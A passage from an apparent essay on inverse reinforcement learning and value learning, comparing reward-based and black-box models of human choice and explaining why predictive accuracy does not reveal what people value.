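In studies of games, prediction errors have led researchers to repair different parts of their models. Fudenberg and Liang (2019), as summarized by Liang, studied games in which two players each choose one action at the same time. A simple theory called Level-1 predicts that people pick the action with the highest average payoff against an opponent who chooses at random. A machine learning algorithm predicted people's choices better, so Fudenberg and Liang looked at games where the algorithm was right and the theory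 was wrong. In those games, people behaved as though they disliked risk.

For example, suppose one action pays 10 or 0 depending on the opponent, and another always pays 4. Level-1 predicts the risky action, because its average payoff is 5. If the utility of a payoff is its square root, the risky action is worth 1.58 on average and the safe one is worth 2, so the model predicts the safe action instead. Level-1 with risk aversion matched the algorithm on the existing data. The new model also predicted well in other games, including games in a later study by other researchers.

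This repair changes how much people value each payoff and leaves the planner unchanged, so the gap seems clearly to have counted against the reward. But someone who values money normally would also choose the safe action if they thought the opponent would make the risky one fail more than 60 percent of the time. The repair's success in new games makes a coincidence unlikely, but people who generally expect the worst from opponents would look risk-averse in those games too.

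Fudenberg and Liang also showed that a theory can look better than it is because of the games researchers choose. They trained an algorithm to predict where Level-1 would do badly, used it to select new games, and collected people's choices in them. Level-1 predicted these choices poorly, but they weren't random, and a different model explained them better.

In another of Liang's examples, the repair changed only the assumed rule for choosing and left the reward, here the players' payoffs, the same. Hirasawa, Kandori and Matsushita (2022) studied people who played the same game repeatedly. The standard learning theory was only about 30 percent complete. The most important inputs to the machine learning models showed that players sorted their actions into two classes and avoided repeating actions from the same class. Adding variables for recent choices made the theory predict as well as the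 best of these models.

### When people seem to ignore the reward

A behavior model may even do better than a reward-based model without any rewards in its input. *Using deep learning to predict human decisions* (Fintz, Osadchy and Hertz, 2022) used data from 965 people who each chose among four doors 150 times. Each door's payoff drifted over time between 1 and 98 points, and participants were told to collect as many points as possible.

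Fintz and colleagues compared three models:

- A reward-oriented model updates its estimate of a door's payoff after each visit and tends to choose the door with the highest estimate. It predicted 68.2 percent of choices correctly.
- A neural network that received the last four choices and payoffs predicted 72.3 percent.
- A reward-oblivious network of the same kind, which received only the last four choices, predicted 69.9 percent.

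People may care about the points even if a network can predict their choices well without receiving the payoffs. Someone who has just found a good door tends to stay there, so past choices carry information about past payoffs, and a network that predicts more of the same will often be right.

The reward-oriented model did well when one door was clearly the best, and fell furthest behind the full network when the payoffs were so close that the choice of door made little difference to the score. If people were pursuing something other than points, we would expect them to neglect the best door at least some of the time, and the model would have done worse when one door was clearly the best. People seem to explore in patterns, such as trying the doors one after another, but the model treats exploration as independent random errors. For most participants, then, the gap probably counts against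 the noise model rather than the reward.

The full network predicted some participants' choices well, but the reward-oriented model captured little of what they did, as if the payoffs hardly affected them. Fintz and colleagues point out that the task didn't pay people for performance. The reward itself may be wrong for these participants, and paying them per point would be one way to test that.

### How far to trust the network

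Using a network to find errors only works if the network predicts human behavior well in the situation being studied. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained fourteen language models on 10.7 million choices from 160 psychology experiments. When they tested eight comparable models, the average losses differed by only 0.028 nats on new participants in familiar experiments, but by 0.244 nats in experiments outside the training data. In an unfamiliar experiment, a researcher could therefore reach quite different conclusions about a theory depending on which model they compared it with.

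The method can work well within familiar experiments. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* describes a case that used Centaur, a large language model trained on human choices, as the reference. The researchers asked another language model to explain how people chose between options with several attributes, and turned its explanation into a formal model. They then revised the formal model after examining choices that Centaur predicted correctly and it didn't. The revised model predicted choices as well as Centaur and was still interpretable. *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (2025) proposes automating more of these steps.

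### False beliefs and overlooked options

In the 40 percent example, the false belief from the original version no longer explains the choices. People who thought that option 1 might fail to deliver, and would then be no worse than option 2, would still have a reason to choose it. The original reward can explain a share below one half only if people believe that option 1 is worse than option 2 on average. They might believe that option 1 has a hidden drawback, or that somebody has probably swapped the two options. If they believe the chance of a swap is 59 percent, the original reward advantage of 2.20 implies that 40 percent of them choose option 1.

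People may also fail to consider option 1 at all. If 56 percent of people in context B overlook it, and the others choose it as often as people in A do, the overall share is again 40 percent. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because she doesn't notice a cheaper, larger packet. A robot that assumes she compared the two will infer that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. In simulations, wrong assumptions about what people had considered usually didn't harm the robot's decisions, but in the worst cases the robot inferred the opposite of what it should have.

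All these accounts fit the existing choices in A and B perfectly, so we have to change something about context B to tell them apart. The table gives the share of people who should choose option 1 after each of three interventions, if the intervention affects only what we intend. "Remove distractions" means giving people time and pointing out both options, without telling them anything about the outcomes. "Raise the stakes" means doubling everything the options deliver.

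| Explanation of the 40 percent in B | Remove distractions | Correct beliefs | Raise the stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People slightly prefer option 2 | 40% | 40% | 31% |
| People strongly prefer option 2 but choose carelessly | 10% | 40% | 31% |
| People think the options have probably been swapped | 40% | 90% | 31% |
| Most people overlook option 1 | 90% | 90% | 44% |
| People have a habit of taking option 2 | 40% | 40% | 86% |

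No single intervention separates all five, but the three together do. Raising the stakes has the same effect on people who prefer option 2 as on people who wrongly believe it is better, because both groups are pursuing what they think is better. Telling people what the options really deliver separates the two groups. If the share stays at 40 percent after people have seen the outcomes for themselves, false belief becomes hard to defend as the explanation.

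Carelessness can't explain the 40 percent by itself, but it can hide how strong a preference is. In the table's first two rows, people prefer option 2 by 0.41 and by 2.20. The choices in the two rows are identical until we remove the distractions.

Real interventions can change more than one thing at once. Information about option 1 also draws attention to it, which is why the fourth row has 90 percent under "Correct beliefs". Higher stakes may make people more careful, but if they prefer option 2, this would only push the share further below 40 percent. Some predicted differences are also small. Reliably distinguishing 40 from 44 percent takes more than a thousand choices in each condition.

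When researchers can't correct people's beliefs, they can sometimes estimate them. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) does this by assuming that people act soft-optimally given what they think their actions do. It first infers those beliefs from tasks with known rewards, then uses them to infer what people want in other tasks. When twelve people played a game in which they land a spacecraft, the inferred beliefs explained their actions better than the game's real physics did. The computer could also use these beliefs to help players, by carrying out whichever action would have the effect a player seemed to expect.

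In simulations of people with false beliefs, standard inverse reinforcement learning inferred the wrong rewards, but the same method inferred accurate ones when it used estimates of those beliefs. One known task is not enough to estimate the beliefs, because any action in it could be explained by saying the person expected it to lead straight to the goal. With several tasks, the same beliefs have to explain actions aimed at different goals. Beliefs and rewards could in principle be inferred together, but Reddy and colleagues found that this usually made the beliefs too hard to learn.

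### When several components are wrong

The replacement test is easiest to interpret when only one component is wrong. Otherwise, the share of the gap attributed to each component depends on which is replaced first. In the original example, with 60 percent in B, freeing either the noise or the reward closes the whole gap, so the second replacement adds nothing. In the 40 percent version, freeing the noise closes 93 percent of the gap if it is done first and none if it is done second.

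Peterson and colleagues made the utility curve flexible before the probability weights, so the 0.92 points from the probability curve are an improvement over a model that already had a flexible utility curve. The gain might have been larger with a straight utility curve, because some behavior that looks like dislike of risk could also come from misjudged odds. It is therefore better to report both what each component achieves alone and what it adds after all the others. For the reward, the second figure matters more because it shows how much behavior the more flexible planner and noise model still can't explain.

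A replacement can also fail because there is too little data to fit it. The most flexible version of Peterson and colleagues' contextual model let utilities and probability weights both depend on everything in the two gambles. It contained the simpler versions as special cases but predicted no better than they did, probably because it had so many parameters. If a flexible planner doesn't close a gap, we should check whether its error still falls with more training data before we attribute the gap to the reward.

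Two errors in a model can cancel out. Suppose people in context B prefer option 2 as strongly as people in context A prefer option 1, but wrongly believe that the options have traded places. They will choose option 1 in 90 percent of cases, just as people in A do. A model that uses A's reward for B and ignores the false belief fits perfectly. If we correct only the belief and keep one reward for both contexts, the model can do no better than predict 50 percent for each option, and a gap of 0.37 nats appears even though the correction was right.

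The opposite mistake is to accept a flexible reward because it closed the gap, when it only compensates for an error in the planner. Suppose people in B choose option 1 in 40 percent of cases because they think the options have been swapped, and we give the model a separate reward for B. The model fits perfectly until someone tells them that the options haven't been swapped. They then choose option 1 in 90 percent of cases, but the model still predicts 40 percent and does worse than a behavior model trained on the new choices by 0.55 nats per choice in B. A model with the original reward and the corrected belief would have predicted the change.

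## Explaining behavior and predicting it

The model explained people's choices incorrectly, but its separate reward for context B let it predict every choice correctly until people learned that nobody had swapped the options. A model that has the causes right can also predict worse than one that has them wrong. How we should interpret a likelihood gap therefore depends partly on whether we wanted an explanation or a prediction.

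*To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2010) defines *explanatory modeling* as using statistical models to test causal explanations, and *predictive modeling* as using a model or algorithm to predict new or future observations. An explanatory modeler starts with a theory about *constructs*, which are abstractions such as trust, anger or poverty, and picks measurable variables to represent them. A predictive modeler needs only the measurable variables and can use any that improve the prediction, whether or not they cause the outcome. For example, the route a driver took yesterday predicts today's route very well but doesn't explain why the driver takes it.

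A reward-based model explains behavior by treating people's values, beliefs and errors as its causes. But we infer the reward from the same behavior we want it to explain. Saying that a man takes the red bus because he likes red buses explains little unless the same reward also accounts for his choices under a different timetable.

Shmueli treats explanatory power and predictive accuracy as two separate dimensions, and each model has some amount of both. One of her examples is Ptolemaic astronomy, in which the sun and planets circle the earth. Sailors kept navigating with it long after astronomers had shown it to be wrong. It predicts well where a planet will appear in the sky, but it would be useless for sending a spacecraft to the planet.

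### When a wrong model predicts better

Shmueli splits the expected squared error of a prediction into three parts:

expected error = Var(Y) + bias² + Var(f̂).

These terms correspond to the entropy, approximation error and estimation error in log loss. Var(Y) is the noise, the bias comes from misspecification, and Var(f̂) measures how much the model's prediction varies from one training sample to another. Someone who wants an explanation tries to keep the bias low, while someone who wants predictions tries to keep the total low and may accept more bias to reduce the variance.

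Her appendix shows when that trade pays off in linear regression. Suppose the detour a driver makes to avoid a toll road, in minutes, is

y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + ε,

where x₁ is the toll, x₂ is how hilly the detour is, and ε is noise with variance σ². We fit this true model to n trips, along with a smaller model that leaves out the hills. We then use both to predict new detours for the same n combinations of toll and hills.

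Each coefficient we estimate adds σ²/n to the average squared error. The true model has two coefficients and no bias, so its error is

σ² + 2σ²/n.

The smaller model has only one coefficient, but it is biased. If hilly detours tend to go with high tolls, the toll can partly stand in for the hills. Let m be the average square of the part of x₂ that x₁ can't predict. The smaller model's error is then

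σ² + σ²/n + β₂²m.

Subtracting one from the other, the false model predicts better when

σ²/n > β₂²m.

(If it leaves out q variables, the left side becomes qσ²/n, and the right side becomes the average square of the part of the omitted variables' joint effect that the remaining variables can't predict.) Dividing both sides by m turns the left side into σ²/(nm), the squared standard error of the estimate of β₂. So leaving out a real cause improves predictions when its effect is smaller than the standard error of our estimate of it.

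For example, suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 2 minutes and one standard deviation of hilliness changes the detour by 0.2 minutes. If hills and tolls are unrelated, the false model predicts better with fewer than 100 trips. If their correlation is 0.9, that threshold rises to about 530 trips. With 10,000 trips at that correlation, the true model's mean squared error exceeds the noise variance by 0.0008, and the false model's exceeds it by 0.0080.

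Estimation error usually hurts the reward-based model less, because that model tends to be smaller, so it doesn't explain why one would predict worse on millions of trips. If a true reward-based model were the larger one, perhaps because it estimated a separate planning depth for every driver, estimation error could make it predict worse, but it would catch up as the data grew.

Imperfect measurement is a better reason to keep a theory when its inferred reward predicts worse than a black-box model. Shmueli argues that explanation and prediction differ because measured variables represent constructs imperfectly. In the Pittsburgh study, for example, road type and number of lanes were only proxies for stress. Even if drivers do trade off time against stress, a network that receives the identity of each road segment could predict better than the inferred reward, however many trips we collected.

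### What a predictive benchmark is good for

Shmueli still thinks explanatory modelers should not ignore prediction. She and Koppius searched 1,072 papers in two leading information-systems journals and found only 52 empirical papers with predictive claims, of which seven had modeled or tested the predictions properly. She recommends using the accuracy of predictive models as a benchmark for how predictable a phenomenon is. If an explanatory model comes close to the benchmark, there is probably little left to understand, but if it falls far short, she expects "substantial practical and theoretical gains" from further work. She also points out that we can see whether a prediction succeeds or fails, whereas data can never confirm an explanatory model and seldom clearly contradict it.

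Tal Yarkoni and Jacob Westfall went further in *Choosing Prediction Over Explanation in Psychology* (2017). They argued that psychologists had focused so much on the causes of behavior that many of their theories were intricate but could hardly predict it, and that more attention to prediction would eventually improve understanding too.

In the 4-in-a-row study, comparing the search model with a network revealed that the model neglected immediate threats, a fault that extensive earlier tests had missed. So when an explanatory model predicts much worse than a black-box one despite ample data, it isn't enough to say that the model was only meant to explain. The gap may mean that the explanation leaves out something important.

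However, the benchmark counts trivial regularities the same as important ones. Kuperwajs and colleagues also improved their predictions by adding a preference for opening in a corner, but this revealed almost nothing about how people plan.

### The dispute over Centaur

Since 2025, psychologists have been arguing about whether Centaur, a model that predicts human behavior very well, thereby explains any of it. Marcel Binz and colleagues made Centaur by fine-tuning a language model with 70 billion parameters on transcripts of psychology experiments with over 60,000 participants. According to Oh and Gobet, it predicted new participants' choices better than the models psychologists had designed for particular experiments, and it generalized to tasks it hadn't trained on.

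Critics suspect that Centaur relies on shortcuts. People often repeat their choices, so the model may be able to guess someone's next choice from earlier ones without using any information about the task. Oh and Gobet describe two studies from 2025, by Xie and Zhu and by Liu and Ding, in which Centaur kept most of its accuracy when the researchers removed the instructions or cut the transcript down to past choices. Each study covered only four experiments.

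Oh and Gobet ran a larger test on 27 experiments, using eight smaller models that they had trained on the same transcripts. For each alteration of the transcript they computed

(ln k − loss with the altered transcript) / (ln k − loss with the full transcript),

where k is the number of options and ln k is the loss from guessing at random. The result is 1 if the alteration does no harm and 0 if the model does no better than guessing.

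| What the transcript contains | Share of the improvement over guessing that remains |
|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 |
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 |
| Past choices, a list of the options, and placeholders for what participants saw and the feedback they got | −0.12 |
| Past choices and a list of the options | −0.26 |

Removing the instructions made the models' predictions only slightly worse, as Liu and Ding had found. Hiding the content of the stimuli and feedback made them much worse, to the point that they were worse than chance. Past choices alone were enough to predict behavior in the two sequential tasks that Xie and Zhu had examined, but not on average across tasks.

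Part of this drop may have occurred because the models had been trained on complete transcripts, not on text full of placeholders. Training a model from scratch on past choices alone would better test how much those choices can predict. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the models ignore the task.

A second test supports the same conclusion. In one experiment, people picked the odd one out of three objects, and the trials were unrelated. Shuffling the earlier trials barely changed the models' predictions. In another experiment, people chose between money now and money later, and each offer depended on the previous answer. Shuffling those trials did change the predictions, as it should.

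Oh and Gobet nevertheless agree with the critics that such models aren't theories of cognition. They write that the models "explain nothing about how a choice is generated" and recommend using them to estimate how much of the behavior in an experiment anyone could predict, which is the benchmark Shmueli has in mind.

A model that uses the same information as a person may still process it in a way that no person does. A reward-based model proposes a mechanism, so it can explain more than a black-box model such as Centaur if the mechanism is right. If the mechanism is wrong, the model gives a false explanation, which may be worse than none.

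### Predicting new people and new gambles

Researchers who compare models of behavior may want to predict what people will do in the same setting, to predict what they will do after something changes, or to find out what they value. The likelihood gap directly measures success only at the first goal. A company that wants to know how many taxis will cross a bridge tomorrow should use the model with the higher held-out log-likelihood, whether or not it explains the drivers' behavior.

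Performance after a change is called *transfer*. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) measured it with data from 44 groups of participants in 14 earlier papers. Like the students in Zurich, the participants had stated what gambles with two possible prizes were worth to them. The paper compared two economic models, expected utility and prospect theory, with two black boxes: a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and kernel regression, which averages the answers to similar gambles.

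The black boxes predicted slightly better for most groups when the models were fitted and tested on the same group. Each model was then fitted to one group and used to predict another. The errors were made comparable by dividing each one by the lowest error any of the methods could achieve when fitted directly to the new group. A ratio of 1 means the model predicts the new group as well as the best method fitted directly to that group.

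The middle 90 percent of these ratios ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. The two did equally well in the most favorable cases, but the random forest could do much worse in others.

The black boxes had trouble mainly with new gambles rather than new people. When Andrews and colleagues looked only at groups that had faced the same gambles, the black boxes predicted new people's choices about as well as the economic models did. Prospect theory has a formula that applies to any prizes and probabilities, whereas a random forest has little basis for a prediction when a gamble is unlike those in its training data. This is encouraging for reward-based models, because predicting choices among new options is one of the main reasons to infer a reward.

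Liang cites a similar result by Gechter and colleagues (2019) on conditional cash transfers, which are payments to families who meet requirements such as keeping their children in school. They found that structural economic models led to better policy recommendations in new places than black-box methods did.

A poor model can also transfer well. Andrews and colleagues point out that a model with the same large error everywhere gets hardly any worse on new data. Such a model would look excellent if we compared it only with its own performance on familiar data, so their ratio uses the best performance of all the methods.

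It also isn't clear how far the result extends. A black box trained on a wider range of gambles might better predict choices about new ones. The evidence from language models is mixed. In familiar experiments, all fourteen of Oh and Gobet's trained models predicted choices better than the best language model without such training, but only three did in new experiments.

Predicting behavior after a deliberate change in people's circumstances is harder still. Andrews and colleagues assume in their forecasts that the new group comes from the same population of groups as the old ones. They think this assumption is unlikely to hold across a policy change unless researchers have data on many such changes.

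### Predicting a driver who reacts to the robot

Sometimes a robot's own actions change the human behavior it is trying to predict. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) studies this in a driving simulation. A robot car is in the middle of three lanes, and trucks block the middle and right lanes ahead. Its best move is to merge left in front of a simulated human driver, who will slow down to make room. If the robot doesn't expect this, it lets the human pass first and loses time.

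Swamy and colleagues gave the robot either a reward-based model, in which the driver wants to make progress, stay in lane and avoid collisions, or a neural network that predicts the driver's actions directly. They first trained both models on data in which the human drove alone. The models then made very similar predictions, and a held-out test on the solo driving data would have shown little difference between them, but they led the robot to different plans. Because the inferred reward included avoiding collisions, the reward-based model predicted that the driver would respond to a merging car, so the robot merged. The network's training data had no examples of a driver reacting to anyone, so its predictions hardly depended on what the robot did, and the robot waited.

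In the first experiment, the simulated driver behaved exactly as the reward-based model assumed. More data didn't help the network, even when it came from the robot's own driving, because a robot that never tries to merge collects no data on how people respond to merging. The network caught up only after Swamy and colleagues included examples of the best possible merging strategy, and it needed roughly ten times as much data.

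The driver was next altered in eight ways that broke the reward-based model's assumptions. For example, one driver had blind spots, another looked only one step ahead, and an aggressive one tried to stay in front of the robot. With enough data, the network caught up with the reward-based model in most cases, but the robot never earned more reward using the network.

The reward-based model helped the robot because of a wrong prediction, not because it predicted people better. It predicted that the aggressive driver would slow down more than he did. The robot's planner looked only a short way ahead, and over that distance merging in front of this driver wasn't worthwhile. The false prediction made the robot merge anyway, which turned out to be the better choice over the whole drive, so the error in the human model compensated for an error in the planner. Swamy and colleagues warn that the two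 errors could just as well reinforce each other elsewhere, and they expect black-box models to do better on average if they get enough data.

In January 2019, Choudhury, Swamy and colleagues released an earlier version of the paper under the same title, in which the black-box models "eventually dominate". The robot started behind a human driver, and its goal was to get him to make room. When the driver looked only one step ahead, the black-box network overtook the reward-based model after about 500 samples. When he was more sensitive to cars in some directions than in others, the network needed about 900. When he panicked and stopped, the robot using the network changed lanes smoothly, while the one using the reward-based model barely got past.

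Swamy and colleagues explain that they replaced this task because most wrong predictions still led to the right plan. Almost any prediction had the human moving out of the way, so the robot did well by continuing forward. The network's training data also differed between the versions. The conclusion therefore probably changed more because of the experiment than because of the merits of the two kinds of model. Both versions measure how much reward the robot earns, so we can't tell from either which model would have had the higher held-out log-likelihood.

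In both versions, the reward-based model tended to do better when both models were trained on the original driver and tested with altered ones. In the earlier version, this was true even for drivers with whom a retrained network would have done much better than the reward-based model. Some of the advantage in the later version was luck, because several of the altered drivers were slower and easier to merge in front of. All of the drivers were simulated, so we don't know how often real people break the assumptions this badly.

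### The smoker

A model that keeps predicting well after many changes can still be wrong about what people value. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) gives exact conditions for how far people's behavior may differ from the assumed human model before the error in the inferred reward exceeds a chosen limit. It concludes that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors in the reward. Hong and colleagues' bound is more reassuring, but it assumes that the data single out one best reward, which a good predictive score doesn't guarantee.

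Steinhardt and Evans, who also devised the 99-day example, describe a case in which better predictions might not help. Bob has smoked for years and would go on smoking even if a treatment existed that worked for everyone. A model in which Bob values smoking predicts his behavior accurately in many situations, but Steinhardt and Evans argue that he may still not value it. If so, a machine that assists him shouldn't offer him cigarettes at random moments. They don't consider withholding them paternalism, since the machine would be following Bob's values rather than somebody else's.

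Bob's behavior may not reveal whether smoking is good for him by his own values. Suppose he accepts a free cigarette 95 percent of the time, and let β be 1. If he chooses according to his values, smoking has a reward advantage of 2.94 over not smoking. But he would also accept 95 percent of the time if smoking had a reward of 1 less than not smoking and a craving multiplied the odds that he smokes by about 52. If we then charge a price that lowers the reward of smoking by 2, both accounts predict that he smokes 72 percent of the time. As long as the craving stays equally strong, their predictions match at every price. Yet a machine that offers Bob a cigarette would help him if the first account is true and harm him if the second is.

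One reply is that Bob does value smoking. He pays for it, would refuse a cure, and keeps smoking when circumstances change, which we would normally take as good evidence that somebody likes something. On this view, if Bob says he doesn't want to smoke, he is mistaken about his preferences or wishes he had different ones. The model's positive reward for smoking is therefore correct, and positing a hidden "true" value that never affects his choices only adds confusion.

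How convincing this reply is depends on why Bob refuses the treatment. If he understands the risks, has no regrets and enjoys smoking, the reply seems correct, and overruling him would be paternalistic. But Steinhardt and Evans suggest that he may be in denial about the effects on his health, or may think he will start again whatever happens. He would then be refusing because of a belief, and might accept the treatment if that belief changed. In that case, there are situations in which he wouldn't smoke, and the model would have failed if we had tested it on one of them.

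The case is hardest if Bob believes the treatment works, knows the risks, refuses it anyway and says he hates being a smoker. His complaints are behavior too, but we could predict them perfectly and still not know whether they are evidence of what he values or just talk. People who agree on what Bob will do can still disagree about whether "value" means whatever drives his choices or what he would endorse after thinking about them.

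Steinhardt and Evans mention a proposal that favors the choices people endorse on reflection. People's decisions may reflect their values better when they have thought for a long time, consulted experts or tried out the options. If so, we could learn what people value just by predicting what they would choose after enough reflection. The problem would then be to transfer from everyday choices to considered ones, and a black-box model trained on enough considered choices might solve it without inferring a reward. But someone would still have to decide how much reflection is enough, and whether what Bob concludes after a month of thought should count for more than what he does every morning. Those decisions require normative assumptions, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't get such assumptions from observing behavior.

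## Why value learning needs a reward that can be optimized

A machine that only has to predict whether Bob will smoke can leave open whether he values smoking. A machine that acts on his behalf can't. *Value learning* is the attempt to have machines learn what people value and then act on it. The argument for giving such a machine a reward, even one that predicts worse than a behavior model, goes roughly like this:

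1. The machine will act for people in situations where it has options or abilities that they lack.
2. To choose well there, it has to rank outcomes, including some that nobody has been able to bring about before.
3. A behavior model ranks actions by how likely people are to take them.
4. How likely people are to take an action depends on their mistakes, habits and limits, and not only on how good the outcome is for them.
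5. So a behavior model doesn't supply the ranking, however well it predicts.

Not every machine needs a reward to optimize. A robot that only has to drive a taxi as well as a good driver can imitate that driver. Armstrong and Mindermann give three reasons to prefer a reward to an imitated policy: the machine must outperform people, work in new environments, or be interpretable. The argument for learning a reward applies only if at least one of these is required.

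When outcomes are uncertain, the second premise requires slightly more than an ordering. To choose between a safe but mediocre plan and a risky one that might turn out very well, the machine has to know how much better the good outcome is than the mediocre one. A reward contains that information, and the machine can *optimize* it by searching for the action with the highest expected total reward.

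### A person who errs 30 percent of the time

A woman chooses between two trains every morning, and only one gets her to work on time. Being on time is worth 1 to her and being late is worth 0, but she takes the wrong train on 30 percent of mornings. A machine will now choose for her. It has watched her long enough that its behavior model gives the true probability of each choice she could make in every situation.

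The machine can copy her by drawing a train at random with her own probabilities, take the train she would be most likely to take, or, if it knows her reward and the timetable, take the train that arrives on time. The last three columns of the table show the average value she gets in each case.

| When she takes the wrong train | Behavior model's loss (nats) | Copying her | Taking her likeliest action | Optimizing her reward |
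|---|---|---|---|---|
| On 30% of mornings of every kind | 0.61 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| On 90% of the mornings when a sign is misleading (a quarter of all mornings), and on 10% of the others | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Whenever a sign is misleading (30% of mornings), and never otherwise | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

If her mistakes are random, her most likely action is always the right one, so the machine doesn't need a reward. As her mistakes become more systematic, her behavior gets easier to predict, but her most likely action is less often the right one. In the last row, the behavior model's predictions are always correct, but a machine that follows them makes her late on 30 percent of mornings.

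A reward-based model can predict her choices less accurately and still identify what she prefers. Suppose it uses one reward for being on time and ignores the signs. It then predicts that she takes the right train 70 percent of the time on every kind of morning (second row), so its predictions are 0.29 nats per choice worse than the behavior model's. But it correctly infers that she prefers to be on time, and a machine that optimizes this reward gets her there on time every day.

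The reward also applies to options she has never had. If the machine can order a taxi that she couldn't have afforded, it can work out whether the taxi would be on time. The behavior model has no record of her taking taxis. However, the last column assumes that the machine has the right reward, which nothing so far guarantees.

### Unlimited data about behavior

More data wouldn't provide that guarantee, as Paul Christiano argues in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, a post in a series on value learning. He supposes that we have unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The problem is to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano calls this the easy version because real projects will never have such a table, but he thinks researchers have made very little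 headway even on it.

The lookup table is a perfect behavior model, but a machine that follows it does what the person would have done, which takes us "exactly to human mimicry and no farther". To do better than the person, the machine needs a model of the person's mistakes to identify which parts of their behavior to discard. In the train example, the machine improves on the woman only if it treats following a misleading sign as a mistake. Christiano therefore considers the error model "the main affair" rather than an afterthought.

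He also argues that we can't learn an error model with the usual machine learning methods, which train a model to predict accurately, because predictive accuracy doesn't distinguish the good part of a decision from the bad. He doesn't think writing the error model by hand is any easier than writing a complete model of human behavior. If there is a principled answer to what the human brain optimizes, he thinks it is most likely something like reproductive success, which isn't what we mean by someone's values.

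Armstrong and Mindermann also assume that the human's policy is perfectly known, and they cite a result on how badly a machine could do. *Regret* is the value someone loses because the machine didn't follow the best policy for their reward. If every reward is still possible, then whatever policy the machine follows, its regret under some reward is at least half the largest possible. With two options and rewards between −1 and 1, for example, the largest possible regret is 2. Tossing a coin limits the expected regret to 1, and no other rule can guarantee less.

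These results are as much a problem for reward inference as for imitation. If they are right, value learning needs a ranking that behavioral data alone can't supply. Christiano accepts that inferring goals works in narrow domains where a simple error model is approximately right, such as driving from one place to another, but he doubts that it will work for designing a city or running a company. The train example is narrow, since hardly anyone would suggest that the woman secretly wants to be late.

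### Whether a behavior model already contains a reward

One could object that a behavior model already ranks outcomes, because we can always find a reward that makes its policy soft-optimal. Researchers have built practical methods on this idea.

*IQ-Learn* (Garg et al., 2021) trains a single function Q(s,a) on an expert's demonstrations. The soft-optimal formula turns Q into a policy, and subtracting the discounted value of the next state from Q gives a reward. Since many rewards fit the same behavior, a penalty on the reward picks out one of them.

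The method imitates very well. After a single demonstration of controlling a simulated humanoid, the learned policy scored 5,227, compared with 5,313 for the expert and at most 645 for three earlier methods. On a simulated hopping robot task, the recovered rewards had a 0.99 correlation with the true ones.

But the high correlation comes from a task with expert demonstrations. Garg and colleagues warn that errors in human data can propagate. They also note that the recovered rewards depend on where actions lead in the original environment, so we can't simply use them in another one. This seriously limits their use for value learning, where the reward matters most when the options change.

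More recent work applies the idea to language models. Developers first train these models to predict the next *token* (a word or piece of a word) in existing text. This is behavior cloning, with the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. *Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model's *logits*, the scores it gives possible next tokens before converting them to probabilities, solve the same kind of problem as the Q function in *IQ-Learn*. The paper concludes that every such model contains a reward that we can extract without further training. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) independently proves a similar equivalence for fine-tuning on example answers.

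The extracted rewards do contain useful information. Li, Vu and colleagues changed the overtime rate in a worked arithmetic answer from 1.2 to 2.2, and the recovered reward was low for the wrong digit. Li, Xu and colleagues used the reward to pick the better of two responses. It was right 70.2 percent of the time, compared with 70.1 percent for the best of four reward models trained for the task. They also trained a math model further on its own reward, and its average score on five math benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8.

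The recovered reward for each token is the one that Cao and colleagues construct for any policy, which is log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s′) when β and γ are 1. When we add these rewards over a whole response, each V(s′) cancels against the V(s) of the next step, so the total is the log probability of the response plus V of the prompt. V of the prompt is the same for every response to that prompt, so ranking the responses by the recovered reward is the same as ranking them by probability. Li, Xu and colleagues themselves note that responses which occur often in the training data get a higher reward.

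If we optimize only this reward, we get the model's most likely response, which matches the strategy of taking the most likely action in the train table. Adding the bonus for randomness that makes a policy soft-optimal gives us the original model back, as in the table's copying strategy. The improvement in math suggests that the model's mistakes were partly random, as in the table's first row.

When a person makes systematic mistakes, the recovered reward is higher for the mistake, as if the person wanted it. On mornings with a misleading sign, the woman takes the wrong train 90 percent of the time. At β = 1, the recovered reward for that train is therefore 2.20 higher than for the right one. A machine that optimizes this reward gets her to work on time on only 75 percent of mornings.

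*Generalist Reward Models* proves that the extracted reward is accurate if the people who wrote the text were soft-optimal for the true reward. This assumption rules out the mistakes we are worried about. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) also lists near-optimal demonstrations among the result's assumptions. *LC-ERD* (2026) restates the proof and describes the recovered reward as a measure of the data's logical consistency, but a common fallacy would also get a high reward.

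We can correct the reward using sources other than behavior. Li, Xu and colleagues worry that a model trained on its own reward could amplify biases from its training data, and they suggest occasional corrections from people or from a system of rules. The reward also depends on the instructions given to the model. It agreed with academic preferences 76.9 percent of the time when the instructions were for an academic setting, but only 30.4 percent of the time when they were for entertainment. So the model doesn't contain one ranking that we could take as people's values, and someone has to choose the instructions.

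A reward extracted from a language model may also be less reliable than one trained separately. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares rewards computed from a model's token probabilities with rewards from a dedicated output layer. Even when both use the same data, training objective and underlying model, those computed from token probabilities tend to generalize worse, especially to unfamiliar data, because they rely more on superficial features of the wording.

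### Reflection and search

Another objection is that, even if copying everyday behavior isn't enough, a machine could copy the choices it predicts people would make after long reflection, as in the proposal that Steinhardt and Evans mention. The woman would probably ignore the misleading sign if she had an hour to study the timetable.

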